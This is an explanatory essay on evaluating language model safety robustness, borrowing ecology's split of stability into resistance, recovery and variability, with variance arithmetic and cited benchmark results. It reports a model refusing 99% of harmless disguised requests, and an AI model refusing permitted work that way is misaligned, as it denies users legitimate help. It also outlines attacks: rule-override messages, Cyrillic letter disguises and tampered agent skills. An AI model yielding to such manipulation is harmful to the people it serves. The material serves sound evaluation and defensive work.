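# Measuring resistance, recovery and variability separately in language model robustness

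## What ecologists mean by stability, and why they split the word

Ecologists use "stability" for several properties of an ecosystem. It can mean that the ecosystem changes little when disturbed, returns to its earlier state afterwards, or fluctuates little in ordinary years. An ecosystem can do well on one of these and badly on the others, and ecologists argued for decades before they distinguished them. Researchers who test language models use "robustness" just as broadly, and the term may cover the same distinct properties.

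A hypothetical ten-turn conversation lets us compare the properties. Each turn is one message from the user and one reply from the model, and an evaluator scores every reply for safety from 0 to 100. In the third turn, the user tries to manipulate the model, for example by claiming that its rules no longer apply, and then returns to ordinary questions. The evaluator also runs the same conversation without the manipulation.

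| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed run | 90 | 92 | 89 | 91 | 88 | 90 | 92 | 89 | 91 | 88 |
| Disturbed run | 90 | 92 | 50 | 61 | 70 | 77 | 82 | 84 | 85 | 83 |

The manipulation is a *perturbation*, a deliberate change whose effect the evaluator wants to know. It is also a *pulse*, because it happens once and stops. If the user repeated the claim in every message, it would be a *press*, a change that stays in place. The undisturbed run, whose scores average 90, provides the *reference state*, the behaviour against which the evaluator judges both change and return.

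*Resistance* is how little the score changes under the perturbation. Here it falls 40 points, from about 90 to 50, so the model keeps 56% of its reference score. *Recovery* is whether, how fast and how completely the score comes back. By turn five, two turns after the manipulation, the gap has shrunk from 40 points to 20. The score averages 84 over the last three turns, so the model has regained 34 of the 40 lost points, or 85%, and seems to have levelled off. *Variability* is how much the score varies without a perturbation, so it has to be measured in the undisturbed run, where the standard deviation from turn to turn is about 1.5 points. (Spread across repeated runs is a separate quantity, and measuring it takes more than one undisturbed run.) The six points still missing at the end are four times the turn-to-turn standard deviation, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though a single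 run under each condition can't rule it out.

The disturbed run averages 77.4 over its ten turns. Another model could score 90 and 92 on the first two turns, drop to 74 at the manipulation and stay there, and its average would also be 77.4. That model resists much better, losing about 16 points where the other lost 40, but it doesn't recover at all.

### How ecologists came to separate the properties

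According to *Unifying the concepts of stability and resilience in ecology* (Van Meerbeek, Jucker and Svenning, 2021), the word "stability" entered ecology in the 1950s. Robert MacArthur proposed the first quantitative measure in 1955, using the number of paths by which energy can flow through a food web. He reasoned that a community with many links is more stable because energy can take another route when one species becomes rare. In Robert May's mathematical models of the early 1970s, however, randomly assembled complex communities were generally less stable than simple ones, and never more stable.

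Part of that disagreement came from the definition of stability. May had asked whether populations return to an equilibrium, not whether the species survive. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, pointed out this difference in discussing May's result and proposed a separate term for each question. He defined *stability* as the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, with a system being more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. He defined *resilience* as how much change a system can absorb while the relationships among its parts stay the same.

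Holling's main case was the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks the forests of eastern Canada. It had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was very rare in between. An outbreak destroys the mature balsam fir but spares most of the spruce and birch. Between outbreaks the fir crowds the spruce and birch, which would eventually disappear without the budworm. The young fir that grows up after each outbreak then feeds later generations of budworm. These species had persisted together for centuries, and Holling argued that they did so because of the fluctuations in budworm numbers. If stability meant only constant insect numbers, the forest would count as highly unstable.

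The Great Lakes fisheries showed the opposite pattern. Before 1930, crews fished lake sturgeon, herring and whitefish intensively. Catches stayed high for a long period, so the catch record didn't show how close the populations were to collapse. The populations then collapsed and showed no sign of recovering when fishing eased.

Holling's split was still coarse, because his "stability" covers both fast return and small fluctuations, which are called recovery and variability above. In 1979, Harrison defined resistance, resilience, persistence and variability separately in mathematical terms, with resilience now meaning return to equilibrium. In Harrison's population model, strong feedback raised both resistance and resilience, except where it made growth sensitive to the factor causing the stress. In that case, there was a trade-off between resistance and resilience.

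Stuart Pimm's 1984 review listed five components of stability in common use. *Navigating the complexity of ecological stability* (Donohue, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2016) restates them. The ten-turn conversation gives values for four of the five.

| Pimm's component | What it measures | In the ten-turn example |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic stability | Whether the system returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance (yes or no) | Unknown, since the disturbance was large |
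| Resilience | How fast the system returns | Half the gap closed in two turns |
| Resistance | The ratio of a variable after the disturbance to its value before | 50/90, or 0.56 |
| Persistence | How long the system keeps one state before it changes in some defined way | Two turns at 80 or above |
| Variability | The standard deviation divided by the mean | 1.5/90, or 1.7% |

*Persistence* is the only new entry. Measuring it requires a threshold between two states, and the choice of 80 is arbitrary. With a threshold of 45, the model would have persisted for the whole conversation.

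More definitions kept arriving. Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, collected 163 definitions of 70 different concepts and concluded that the general term was "so ambiguous as to be useless". They replaced it with constancy (staying essentially unchanged), resilience (returning to the reference state after a temporary disturbance) and persistence. They also proposed three questions to put to any statement about stability:

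1. Which property does the statement concern?
2. To what situation does it apply? Six features fix the situation: the variable of interest, the level of description, the reference state, the disturbance, the spatial scale and the temporal scale.
3. Does the statement stay within that situation, or does it infer the stability of the whole system from one property in one setting?

The claim "This model is stable" fails the checklist's first question. A claim about the invented conversation that would pass is that, within seven turns, the safety score recovered 85% of the drop caused by one manipulative message, measured against an undisturbed run. Most of the checklist applies easily to language models, but spatial scale has no obvious counterpart. The nearest is probably the range of topics and users that the test samples. Evaluators are most likely to go wrong on the third question, because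 readers who see a good score on one kind of attack will naturally assume it describes the model in general.

### Two meanings of resilience

Pimm used "resilience" to mean the speed at which a system returns to equilibrium, while Holling used it to mean the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it flips into a different regime. *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) calls the first engineering resilience and the second ecological resilience. Engineering resilience concerns behaviour near a single equilibrium, and its measures are resistance to disturbance and speed of return. In the usual picture of a ball in a cup, engineering resilience is how hard the ball is to push and how quickly it rolls back to the bottom, and ecological resilience is how far it can be pushed before it goes over the rim.

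African grasslands show how a system's output can become steadier while the system becomes less able to absorb a shock. Wild herds grazed the land in intense bursts with rests between, which maintained a mix of deep-rooted grasses that survive drought and more productive grasses that don't. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing by cattle. Output became more constant and, in the short term, higher, but the drought-resistant grasses declined, and a drought that the land would once have absorbed could turn it into shrubland.

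The mathematics makes the conflict sharper. Let *x* be the distance from equilibrium. Pimm's version assumes that the system returns at a rate proportional to that distance, d*x*/d*t* = −*kx*, so that *x* shrinks exponentially. The time it takes to fall to a fraction *f* of its starting value is then

*T* = ln(1/*f*) / *k*

and the size of the original displacement has dropped out. In the invented conversation half the gap closed in two turns, so *k* is about 0.35 per turn. If the equation held everywhere, half the gap would close in two turns whether the manipulation had cost 10 points or 80.

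*Return times and resilience*, a mathematical appendix on this clash of definitions, adds an unstable equilibrium at some distance from the stable one, which acts as the rim of the cup. The system moves slowly near the rim, so it can take very long to return even when *k* is large, and past the rim it does not return. A large *k* measured after mild disturbances therefore does not indicate where the rim is. The appendix treats extrapolating from small disturbances to large ones as a common error that makes people too optimistic about interventions in nature.

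The engineering definition is still valid. Holling accepted that if a system has only one stable state, or can be designed to have only one, measures such as return time are the only ones available. The two camps disagree about whether the system at hand has other stable states, which is an empirical question.

The two usages have survived largely because the people who hold them seldom cite each other. Van Meerbeek and colleagues mapped 2,028 articles by their keywords and citations and found two clusters with very weak links between them. They recommend keeping "resilience" for the rate of return, and they call the size of disturbance that a system can withstand its *tolerance*. Usage still varies. *Quantifying the impact of ecological memory on the dynamics of interacting communities* (2022) uses "resistance" for the strongest perturbation from which a community still recovers, which is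 roughly what Holling called resilience. *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators* (2026) defines resilience as the ability both to absorb disturbances and to recover from them. Writers who need to be understood do better to avoid "resilience" except when reporting someone else's use of it.

### What ecologists went on to measure

Ecologists agree that stability has several parts, but few have measured more than one. Donohue and colleagues searched seven general journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Ecology*, and found 354 papers that measured ecological stability. Of these, 93% of the theoretical studies and 85% of the experimental and observational ones looked at only one part.

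The two groups also tended to choose different facets. Most theoretical papers (57%) asked whether a system returns to equilibrium, but only 4% of empirical papers did. Empirical researchers mostly measured variability, in 61% of experiments and 72% of observational studies. Resistance appeared in 7% of all the papers, and resilience, meaning speed of return, in another 7%. The studies were also narrow in how they treated disturbances, with 70% of theoretical studies using a single pulse and only 15% of all studies accounting for the disturbance's size.

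Donohue and colleagues attribute much of variability's dominance to convenience, which seems right. Measuring variability takes only a series of observations. Measuring resistance takes a disturbance of known size and timing, and a comparison with the system before the disturbance or without it, while measuring recovery requires continued observation afterwards. The survey has limits, as they partly concede, because specialised journals may cover facets that general ones neglect. Its search terms also included "resilience" and "resistance" but not "variability", which if anything makes variability's dominance more striking.

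Some recent papers are clearer about the different kinds of stability. *Fast seasonal growth promotes regional stability by strengthening local temporal stability* (2026), a study of grasslands in Inner Mongolia, measures temporal stability, resistance and recovery separately. *Resistance and Resilience of Species Composition* (2025), on a thirty-year meadow experiment, treats it as long accepted that stability has different facets. But a 2024 review, *Stability in plant–pollinator communities across organizational levels*, argues that the number of definitions and metrics still holds back understanding. Ecologists agree that stability has many dimensions but have never agreed on what those dimensions are or what to call them.

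Ecologists disagree about what stability includes, as well as what to call its parts. Pimm counted variability as a component of stability, but Van Meerbeek and colleagues leave it out. They object that a system may be constant only because nothing has disturbed it. For decades, managers of national parks in the western United States put out small fires, and the forests looked steady while fuel built up for very large ones. Similarly, a language model that gives nearly identical safe answers to a thousand ordinary questions has low variability, but its resistance is still unknown.

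Even a shared name doesn't guarantee a shared number. Van Meerbeek and colleagues calculate resistance by a different formula from Pimm's, which they adapted from an index that Orwin and Wardle proposed in 2004:

resistance = 1 − 2|*S*ref − *S*after| / (*S*ref + |*S*ref − *S*after|)

where *S*ref is the reference value and *S*after the value at a fixed time following the perturbation. The result is 1 when nothing changes and can't fall below −1. For the drop from 90 to 50 it comes to 0.38, where Pimm's ratio gives 0.56. Either number is usable, provided that the evaluator states the formula.

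### Objections from philosophers

Mathematical ecologists borrowed a candidate for a single exact definition from physics. An equilibrium is *Lyapunov stable* if a system that starts close enough to it stays close. Formally, for any distance ε there is a smaller distance δ such that a system displaced by less than δ always stays within ε of the equilibrium. If the system also eventually returns to the equilibrium, the equilibrium is *asymptotically stable*.

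Justus (2008), in *Ecological and Lyapunov Stability*, argues that this definition misrepresents perturbations because it treats them as changes to a model's variables, such as the number of animals in each species, and holds the parameters fixed. A drought also changes parameters, such as birth rates and the strength of competition between species. Justus cites a class of predator–prey models that are stable after any displacement of the populations, but only while the effects of predator on prey and of prey on predator balance exactly. A slight change in those effects can destroy the stability. The models also need an even number of species, which has no biological justification. Justus would add a test of *structural* stability, which covers changes to the parameters, but admits that the mathematics is much harder.

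Language models offer a fair parallel. A hostile message changes the model's input, while further training changes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Testing whether a model withstands a hostile message therefore doesn't measure whether it would withstand further training.

Mikkelson (1997) raised a different concern in *Methods and metaphors in community ecology*, arguing that ecologists should be suspicious of any definition that lets them settle an important empirical question without collecting data. For example, if stability requires every species in a community to return to its earlier numbers, a community of fifty species is less likely to count as stable than one of ten, simply because more species could fail to return. The definition then partly settles the debate about diversity before anyone does fieldwork.

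Justus has two replies. The first is that whether the chance of passing really falls as species are added is an empirical question, because extra species have a stabilising effect in some models. The second is that a precise definition sometimes ought to dissolve an old question, if the question rested on a confusion. Both are good replies for ecology, but Mikkelson's arithmetic still matters for testing. If a model has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt, independently, and passes a test only if it never fails, it will pass a ten-prompt test about 90% of the time and a fifty-prompt test about 61% of the time, so the same model looks worse on the longer test only because of how a pass is defined.

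### Some facts about language models

A language model writes its reply one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers, so there is some variability even without a perturbation.

The *context* is all the input the model uses to produce a reply: standing instructions from the developer, the conversation so far, and any documents someone has supplied. The weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, so anything that carries over from one turn to the next does so through the context. The context includes the model's own earlier replies, so a bad reply at turn three is part of the input at turn four.

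A disturbance can begin as a pulse and then act as a press. The user in the invented example sent one manipulative message and stopped, which is a pulse, but the message is still in the context at turn ten unless someone deletes it. Donohue and colleagues describe the same problem in nature, where a chemical spill is brief but the contamination remains and acts as a press.

An *agent* is a language model that can take actions, such as running code, searching the web or editing files. The software around it, its *scaffold*, stores its memory, runs its tools and controls what input it gets next. A failed tool or a web page containing hostile instructions can perturb an agent. The agent's mistakes can also have effects outside the conversation, such as a deleted file, that remain even if the agent goes back to behaving well.

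One of the most common safety measures for these systems is the *attack success rate*, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. If 12 of 100 attempts get a model to give instructions it should refuse to give, the rate is 12%. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt, since an attacker allowed ten phrasings of a request will succeed more often than one allowed a single try. It usually records only whether the unwanted behaviour appeared, so a model that returns to refusing on the next turn and one that keeps complying for the rest of the conversation can both score 12%.

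## Setting up the test and measuring run-to-run variability first

Measures of resistance and recovery both compare disturbed behaviour with undisturbed behaviour. Language models give different answers from run to run even without a disturbance, so an evaluator needs to know how much undisturbed runs differ from each other before attributing a difference between a disturbed run and an undisturbed one to the disturbance. The size of this variation depends on what the evaluator runs and scores.

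### Choices to fix before any run

Grimm and Wissel's questions about ecosystems turn into eight choices for a language model test. The table fills them in for the ten-turn conversation.

| Choice | Entry for the ten-turn example |
|---|---|
| System tested | One model with fixed weights and fixed developer instructions, no tools |
| Variable scored | Safety of each reply from 0 to 100, according to one named judge |
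| Reference state | Average score at the same turn across undisturbed runs |
| Time scale | Ten turns, seven of them after the manipulation |
| Size of the perturbation | One 40-word message claiming that the rules no longer apply |
| Duration | One turn (pulse), or every turn from the third onwards (press) |
| Frequency | One episode per conversation |
| Direction | Constant, with no escalation |

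The *system tested* can be a set of weights, a model with its scaffold, or a whole product with its filters and updates. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents innocent tasks along with tampered "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a type of work. GLM-5.1 took the unsafe action in 50.3% of 155 cases in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and in 33.5% in Anthropic's Claude Code. MiniMax-M2.7 had almost the same rate in both (33.5% and 34.2%). An evaluator therefore can't attribute a result from one scaffold to the weights alone.

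A badly chosen variable can hide the effect. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) disguised requests by replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of the disguised harmful requests, up from 92% in plain text, so on harmful requests alone it seemed to resist the disguise. But it also refused 99% of the disguised harmless requests, up from 10%. Zhang and colleagues measure the *harm gap*, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. It fell from 0.82 to zero.

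For the *reference state*, the evaluator chooses either a matched undisturbed run or a fixed standard of acceptable conduct. This choice can change the result, because a model that scores 60 when undisturbed can return to 60 after a manipulation and still fall short of a standard of 80. The *time scale* also affects the result. In the ten-turn example, an evaluator who stopped at turn five would report 50% recovery instead of 85%.

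The last four choices describe the perturbation. Donohue and colleagues define a disturbance's magnitude by how far the environment departs from its undisturbed condition, so magnitude measures the strength of the force, not the damage. If evaluators instead called an attack "large" only when it did a lot of harm, every model would by definition resist small attacks and fail large ones. Text has no natural unit of force, though. An evaluator can count words, messages or the share of the context that the attacker controls, but a short persuasive message may have more effect than a long clumsy one.

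*Direction* describes how the other features change over time, as when a user starts with mild requests and escalates. Donohue and colleagues found that only one of the 354 papers they reviewed had studied direction in ecosystems.

### Four arms, with the undisturbed ones first

With these choices fixed, the evaluator can run the same prompts or conversations under four conditions, or *arms*:

1. an undisturbed run
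2. a second undisturbed run with identical inputs
3. a run with the perturbation as a pulse
4. a run with the perturbation as a press

The two undisturbed arms give the *stochastic floor*, which is how often runs from the same start differ by chance alone. The early turns of the pulse arm measure resistance, and the later turns measure recovery. The press arm shows how the model behaves while the pressure continues, and comparing it with the pulse arm shows how much stopping the pressure helps.

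The undisturbed arms should contain a harmless message of similar length and format wherever the pulse arm contains the manipulation. Otherwise the evaluator can't separate the effect of the manipulation from the effect of its length and format. Zhang and colleagues ran this control for their disguised requests, which normally sit inside a template announcing that the text is encoded. When they put undisguised text inside the template, Llama's harm gap dropped from 0.83 to 0.16, so most of the disguise's apparent effect on that model came from the announcement. On Qwen 2.5 7B the template made almost no difference, and the altered letters caused nearly all of the effect.

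The undisturbed arms come first because the rest of the plan depends on how much they vary. If two undisturbed runs disagree on 2% of prompts, a modest test can detect an attack that changes 10% of outcomes, but if they disagree on 30%, the same test probably can't. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) measured a floor of about 35% between undisturbed runs in loops where a model's output becomes its next input. Running these arms early also exposes a faulty judge or an unreliable tool before attack results give the evaluator a reason to prefer one explanation over another.

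The evaluator should still do some undisturbed runs alongside the disturbed ones, because a hosted model may have changed by then. An evaluator who did all the undisturbed runs on Monday and the disturbed runs on Friday would mistake such a change for an effect of the attack.

### Where run-to-run differences come from

Four sources can make two undisturbed runs differ, and each calls for its own comparison.

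| Source | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Keep everything else fixed and change only the random seed |
| Numerical effects | Set the temperature to 0, repeat the run and compare the texts character by character |
| Environment | Replay recorded tool results from a saved starting state, then compare with live tools |
| Judge | Score the same saved text several times, then give it to a different judge |

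*Sampling* is the random choice of each next piece of text. The *seed* is the number that starts the random number generator, and the *temperature* controls how often less likely pieces are chosen. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable piece, which is called *greedy decoding*. Greedy decoding often gives different text from run to run, even though it should give the same text every time.

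This happens because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the batch's size and contents can change the order of the additions. If two candidate pieces are almost tied, a tiny difference decides which one ranks first. Every later piece depends on that one, so the texts can then diverge completely.

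*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) credits Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this dependence on batches as a primary reason hosted models seem random. Custom code that keeps the order of operations fixed can make repeated outputs bit-for-bit identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy decoding across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Outputs varied at the usual 16-bit precision, while 32-bit precision removed nearly all the variance in the probability of the most likely token. Customers of a hosted model usually can't control the code or the precision, so they have to measure the variation.

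The size of run-to-run variability depends on what is scored. In *LLM Stability*, Atil, Chittams and colleagues (2024) ran eight multiple-choice tasks five times each at temperature 0 with fixed seeds. On the median task, GPT-4o produced five identical texts for only 3% of questions but gave the same answer all five times for 90%. Its accuracy on college mathematics still ranged from 70% to 77% across the five runs. These are old models, but the much greater variation in wording than in answers is a good reason to measure variability in the safety score itself rather than in the text.

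Setting the temperature to 0 also changes what the evaluator measures. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of refusing a request and a 49% chance of complying. With greedy decoding it will refuse every time, but users of a product that runs at temperature 1 will see it comply in about half of their conversations. Messing (2026) likewise argues in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that greedy decoding hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. Temperature 0 is useful for isolating numerical effects, but the main test should use the deployed system's temperature.

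The *environment* matters mostly for agents. A search engine may return different pages an hour later, or a tool may time out. If runs agree when they use recorded tool results but differ when they use live tools, the tools are causing the variation. A recording only works while the agent makes the same calls as before, so this comparison is most reliable over the first few steps.

Judges add two kinds of error. A language model judge may score the same text differently on two occasions, and it may also be consistently stricter than another judge. Repeating the scoring with the same judge will reveal the first kind of error but not the second.

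Messing measured how much the second kind matters on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using 141 prompt-and-response pairs from four models and a panel of three judges. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score. Disagreements about particular items added 16.7%, and the wording of the judging prompt added less than 0.5%. Differences between repeated calls to the same judge contributed almost nothing to that variance. Messing recommends a small pilot that crosses several judges, prompts and items, because the largest source of error differs between tests. Using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with eight repetitions of each call, cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost.

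### Splitting the variance of a yes/no outcome

Many safety scores are binary, with 1 for an unsafe reply (a failure) and 0 for a safe one (a success). Let *p* be a prompt's failure rate, meaning the share of runs that would fail if the evaluator repeated the prompt indefinitely, and let p̄ be the average of *p* over all prompts. Squaring 0 or 1 doesn't change it, so a binary score with mean *m* has variance *m* − *m*², or *m*(1 − *m*).

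The variance across runs of one prompt is therefore *p*(1 − *p*), and the variance across all prompts and runs together is p̄(1 − p̄). To connect them, average the first over prompts and write out the variance of the failure rates themselves:

E[*p*(1 − *p*)] = p̄ − E[*p*²]

Var(*p*) = E[*p*²] − p̄²

Adding the two lines cancels E[*p*²] and leaves

p̄(1 − p̄) = E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + Var(*p*)

The first term on the right is the variance between runs of the same prompt, and the second is the variance between prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them prediction variance and data variance. Two hypothetical models show why it matters to separate them.

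| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | 10% on every prompt | 100% on a tenth of the prompts, 0% on the rest |
| Average failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Total variance | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Within prompts | 0.09 | 0 |
| Between prompts | 0 | 0.09 |
| Chance that two runs of a prompt disagree | 18% | 0% |

If the evaluator runs each prompt once, both models should fail about 10% of the time, and the results won't distinguish them. They need different responses, though, because model B's developer can find the failing prompts and work on them, whereas model A has a small chance of failing on any prompt.

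The second undisturbed arm makes it possible to estimate the two terms of the split separately, as the last row shows. Two runs of a prompt disagree when one fails and the other doesn't, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the disagreement rate between the two undisturbed arms estimates twice the within-prompt variance. Half that rate gives the first term, and subtracting the first term from p̄(1 − p̄) gives the second.

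When each run is scored pass or fail, the variance on a single prompt depends only on the failure rate. A prompt that fails 10% of the time has a variance of 0.09. Scores from 0 to 100 work differently, since a model that averages 90 could have a standard deviation of 1 or of 10. Pimm's measure of variability, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is misleading for rare failures. It is 3 for a failure rate of 10% and about 10 for a rate of 1%, so the safer prompt appears more variable. The same arithmetic limits any score for how consistently an agent succeeds on a single task.

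Subtracting the stochastic floor can hide an attack's effect. Suppose a prompt fails in half of undisturbed runs and in every attacked run. By the formula, two undisturbed runs disagree 50% of the time, and so do an undisturbed run and an attacked one. Subtracting the floor from the disagreement under attack gives zero, although the attack doubled the failure rate. Evaluators should therefore compare failure rates between arms as well as count disagreements.

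Lowering the temperature can reduce run-to-run variance while increasing the variance between questions. When Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run-to-run noise was the larger source of variance at temperature 0.8 and differences between questions were the larger source at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Wang's data all come from tests with correct answers, so the balance may differ for safety tests.

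### How many runs are enough

A prompt that fails with probability *p* passes *n* independent runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that has to be 0.05 or less:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a 10% failure rate the right-hand side is 28.4, so the evaluator needs 29 runs. For a 1% failure rate the evaluator needs 299. The number of runs needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. If 29 runs produce no failures, that is good evidence that the rate is below about 10%, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

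If a prompt fails in 10% of runs, an evaluator has a 27% chance of seeing at least one failure in three runs and a 65% chance in ten. Estimating that failure rate to within three percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 385 runs of the prompt.

Few evaluators can afford that for every prompt, and for an average over prompts they don't have to. With *N* prompts and *K* runs of each, the variance of the average failure rate is

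Var(*p*)/*N* + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/(*NK*)

If the total number of runs, *NK*, is fixed, the second part is fixed too, and only more prompts can reduce the first. New prompts therefore reduce the error in an average more than repeats do. Messing found this on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of runs on new questions first and then on new wordings.

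An evaluator still needs at least two runs per prompt, because one run can't separate the two kinds of variance. Wang calculates the variance across runs for each question and then averages those variances. This gives a more precise estimate than computing an overall score for each run and measuring how much those scores differ. In an example with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from overall scores has about 500 times the variance of the per-question estimate, since five overall scores contain far less information than 100 separate comparisons. Wang's method works only if the runs are independent for each question.

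A sensible compromise is to run every prompt twice in the undisturbed arms, then give 29 or more runs to the prompts where a failure would be serious or the first two runs disagreed.

### What repeated runs have found

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) gives the most direct measurements for safety, covering four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen sent each model 876 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round its refusals. Each request was run with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 replies in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request "flips" if its label changes at least once across these 20 settings.

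| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | All 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The single-temperature columns measure run-to-run variability better than the last column, which mixes in a deliberate change of settings and covers four times as many runs. More runs mean more chances to flip. A request that fails 10% of the time has a 41% chance of flipping within five runs and an 88% chance within 20, so flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable.

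The flip rate also depends on how partial compliance is labelled. Across all 20 settings it averaged 24.9%, but it fell to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. When a second judge labelled the Llama replies, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Instability therefore seems to vary widely between prompts, which an average conceals.

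Larsen also separated the judge's variability from the model's by looking at requests where the model gave identical text under all five seeds, since any change of label there must come from the judge. At temperature 0, these made up 73.4% of requests for Llama but only 17.6% for Qwen 2.5. The label changed on 1 of 643 such requests for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. The judge alone therefore caused at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips. If the same 5.8% applied to all 876 requests, the judge would cause about 51. This is a rough guess, because identical replies may not be typical of the rest, but it makes the 9.2% in the table a doubtful estimate of the model's own variability. The judge ran at temperature 1, which an evaluator can easily avoid.

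Requests that the models complied with more often were also less stable, and Larsen interprets this as a sign that the models respond inconsistently to borderline requests. Some of the correlation is arithmetic, because when a model refuses nearly everything, each extra compliant reply shrinks the majority. Larsen also recommends at least three runs per request, since the majority label from three Llama runs matches the majority from all 20 for 95% of requests. Three runs are reasonable for finding a model's usual behaviour but too few for finding a rare failure, which matters because an attacker who can retry needs only one such failure.

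Zhang and colleagues found similar instability even with greedy decoding, which involves no sampling. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests and 100 matched harmless ones. When they repeated a condition, only 12% to 58% of the replies were identical, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped. Across four to eight repeats per model, the harm gap varied by 0.01 to 0.06. They attribute this to changes in batch composition. The judge may also contribute, because when it rescored unchanged replies in a separate check, the new verdicts differed from the old ones by 0.00 to 0.04.

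That 0.06 is a *repeatability limit*, meaning that a smaller difference in harm gap could appear between two runs of the same model. The drop from 0.82 to zero is far larger. With only 100 requests of each kind, the choice of requests introduces more error than run-to-run variation does, and Zhang and colleagues don't treat results that differ by less than roughly 0.15 as distinguishable. They also simulated how far four identical models would spread apart by chance, but they note that such a simulation can't detect numerical effects, which can only be detected by repeating the actual runs.

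Jin and colleagues ran the same 60 of SkillSafetyBench's attack cases three times, with GPT-5.4 in Codex as the agent. They used fixed rules instead of a judge to decide whether the unsafe action had happened. The attacks succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 cases, an average of 43.9% with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. They conclude that the benchmark's overall results are reasonably robust to chance.

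The totals are steadier than the cases behind them. Each of the six risk areas contains ten cases.

| Risk area | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in context | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Scope of authority | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Code execution | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Data boundaries | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Memory and audit | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Knowledge and supply chain | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 29 |

Between the first two runs, two areas gained six successes in total and three areas lost six, so at least 12 of the 60 cases (20%) changed outcome even though the total number of successes stayed at 25. That much disagreement would be a serious problem for anyone who follows individual cases, as a test of recovery must. The first run came from the original evaluation and the other two were later reruns, so a change in the system could explain part of the difference.

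These repeats also took place under attack, so they measure the spread within a disturbed arm, which an evaluator needs for the error bars, but not the agent's undisturbed variability. Jin and colleagues ran the original tasks without the attacks, and the agent fully completed 50.0% of them, compared with 31.7% under attack. But they ran each task only once without an attack, so we can't tell how often those outcomes would change from run to run.

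### Run-to-run spread is not fluctuation over time

Ecologists usually measure variability by following one ecosystem for years, which is more like measuring turn-to-turn spread within one conversation than run-to-run spread. An evaluator can run a language model repeatedly from the same starting point, but ecologists can't restart a forest from the same day, so most ecological field data has no close equivalent of run-to-run spread.

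Turn-to-turn variability and run-to-run variability can differ completely. Suppose the safety score stays constant within each of ten undisturbed conversations, but at 80 in one, 85 in another and 95 in a third. Turn-to-turn variability is then zero, while run-to-run variability is large. If every conversation instead scores 95 on the easy questions and 80 on the hard ones, with the questions in the same order, the scores vary a lot between turns but not between runs.

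Donohue and colleagues point out that ecological measures of variability also commonly assume that fluctuations are *stationary*, with no underlying trend. Long conversations may break that assumption, because each reply becomes part of the next input. If an undisturbed model's score falls from 90 to 70 over fifty turns, an evaluator who takes the standard deviation across turns would count the decline as fluctuation. The evaluator can instead plot the average of many undisturbed runs at each turn to see the trend, then measure how far each run departs from it. The same average is the right reference state for recovery, since a disturbed run should return to the score an undisturbed run would have by then, not to its own starting score.

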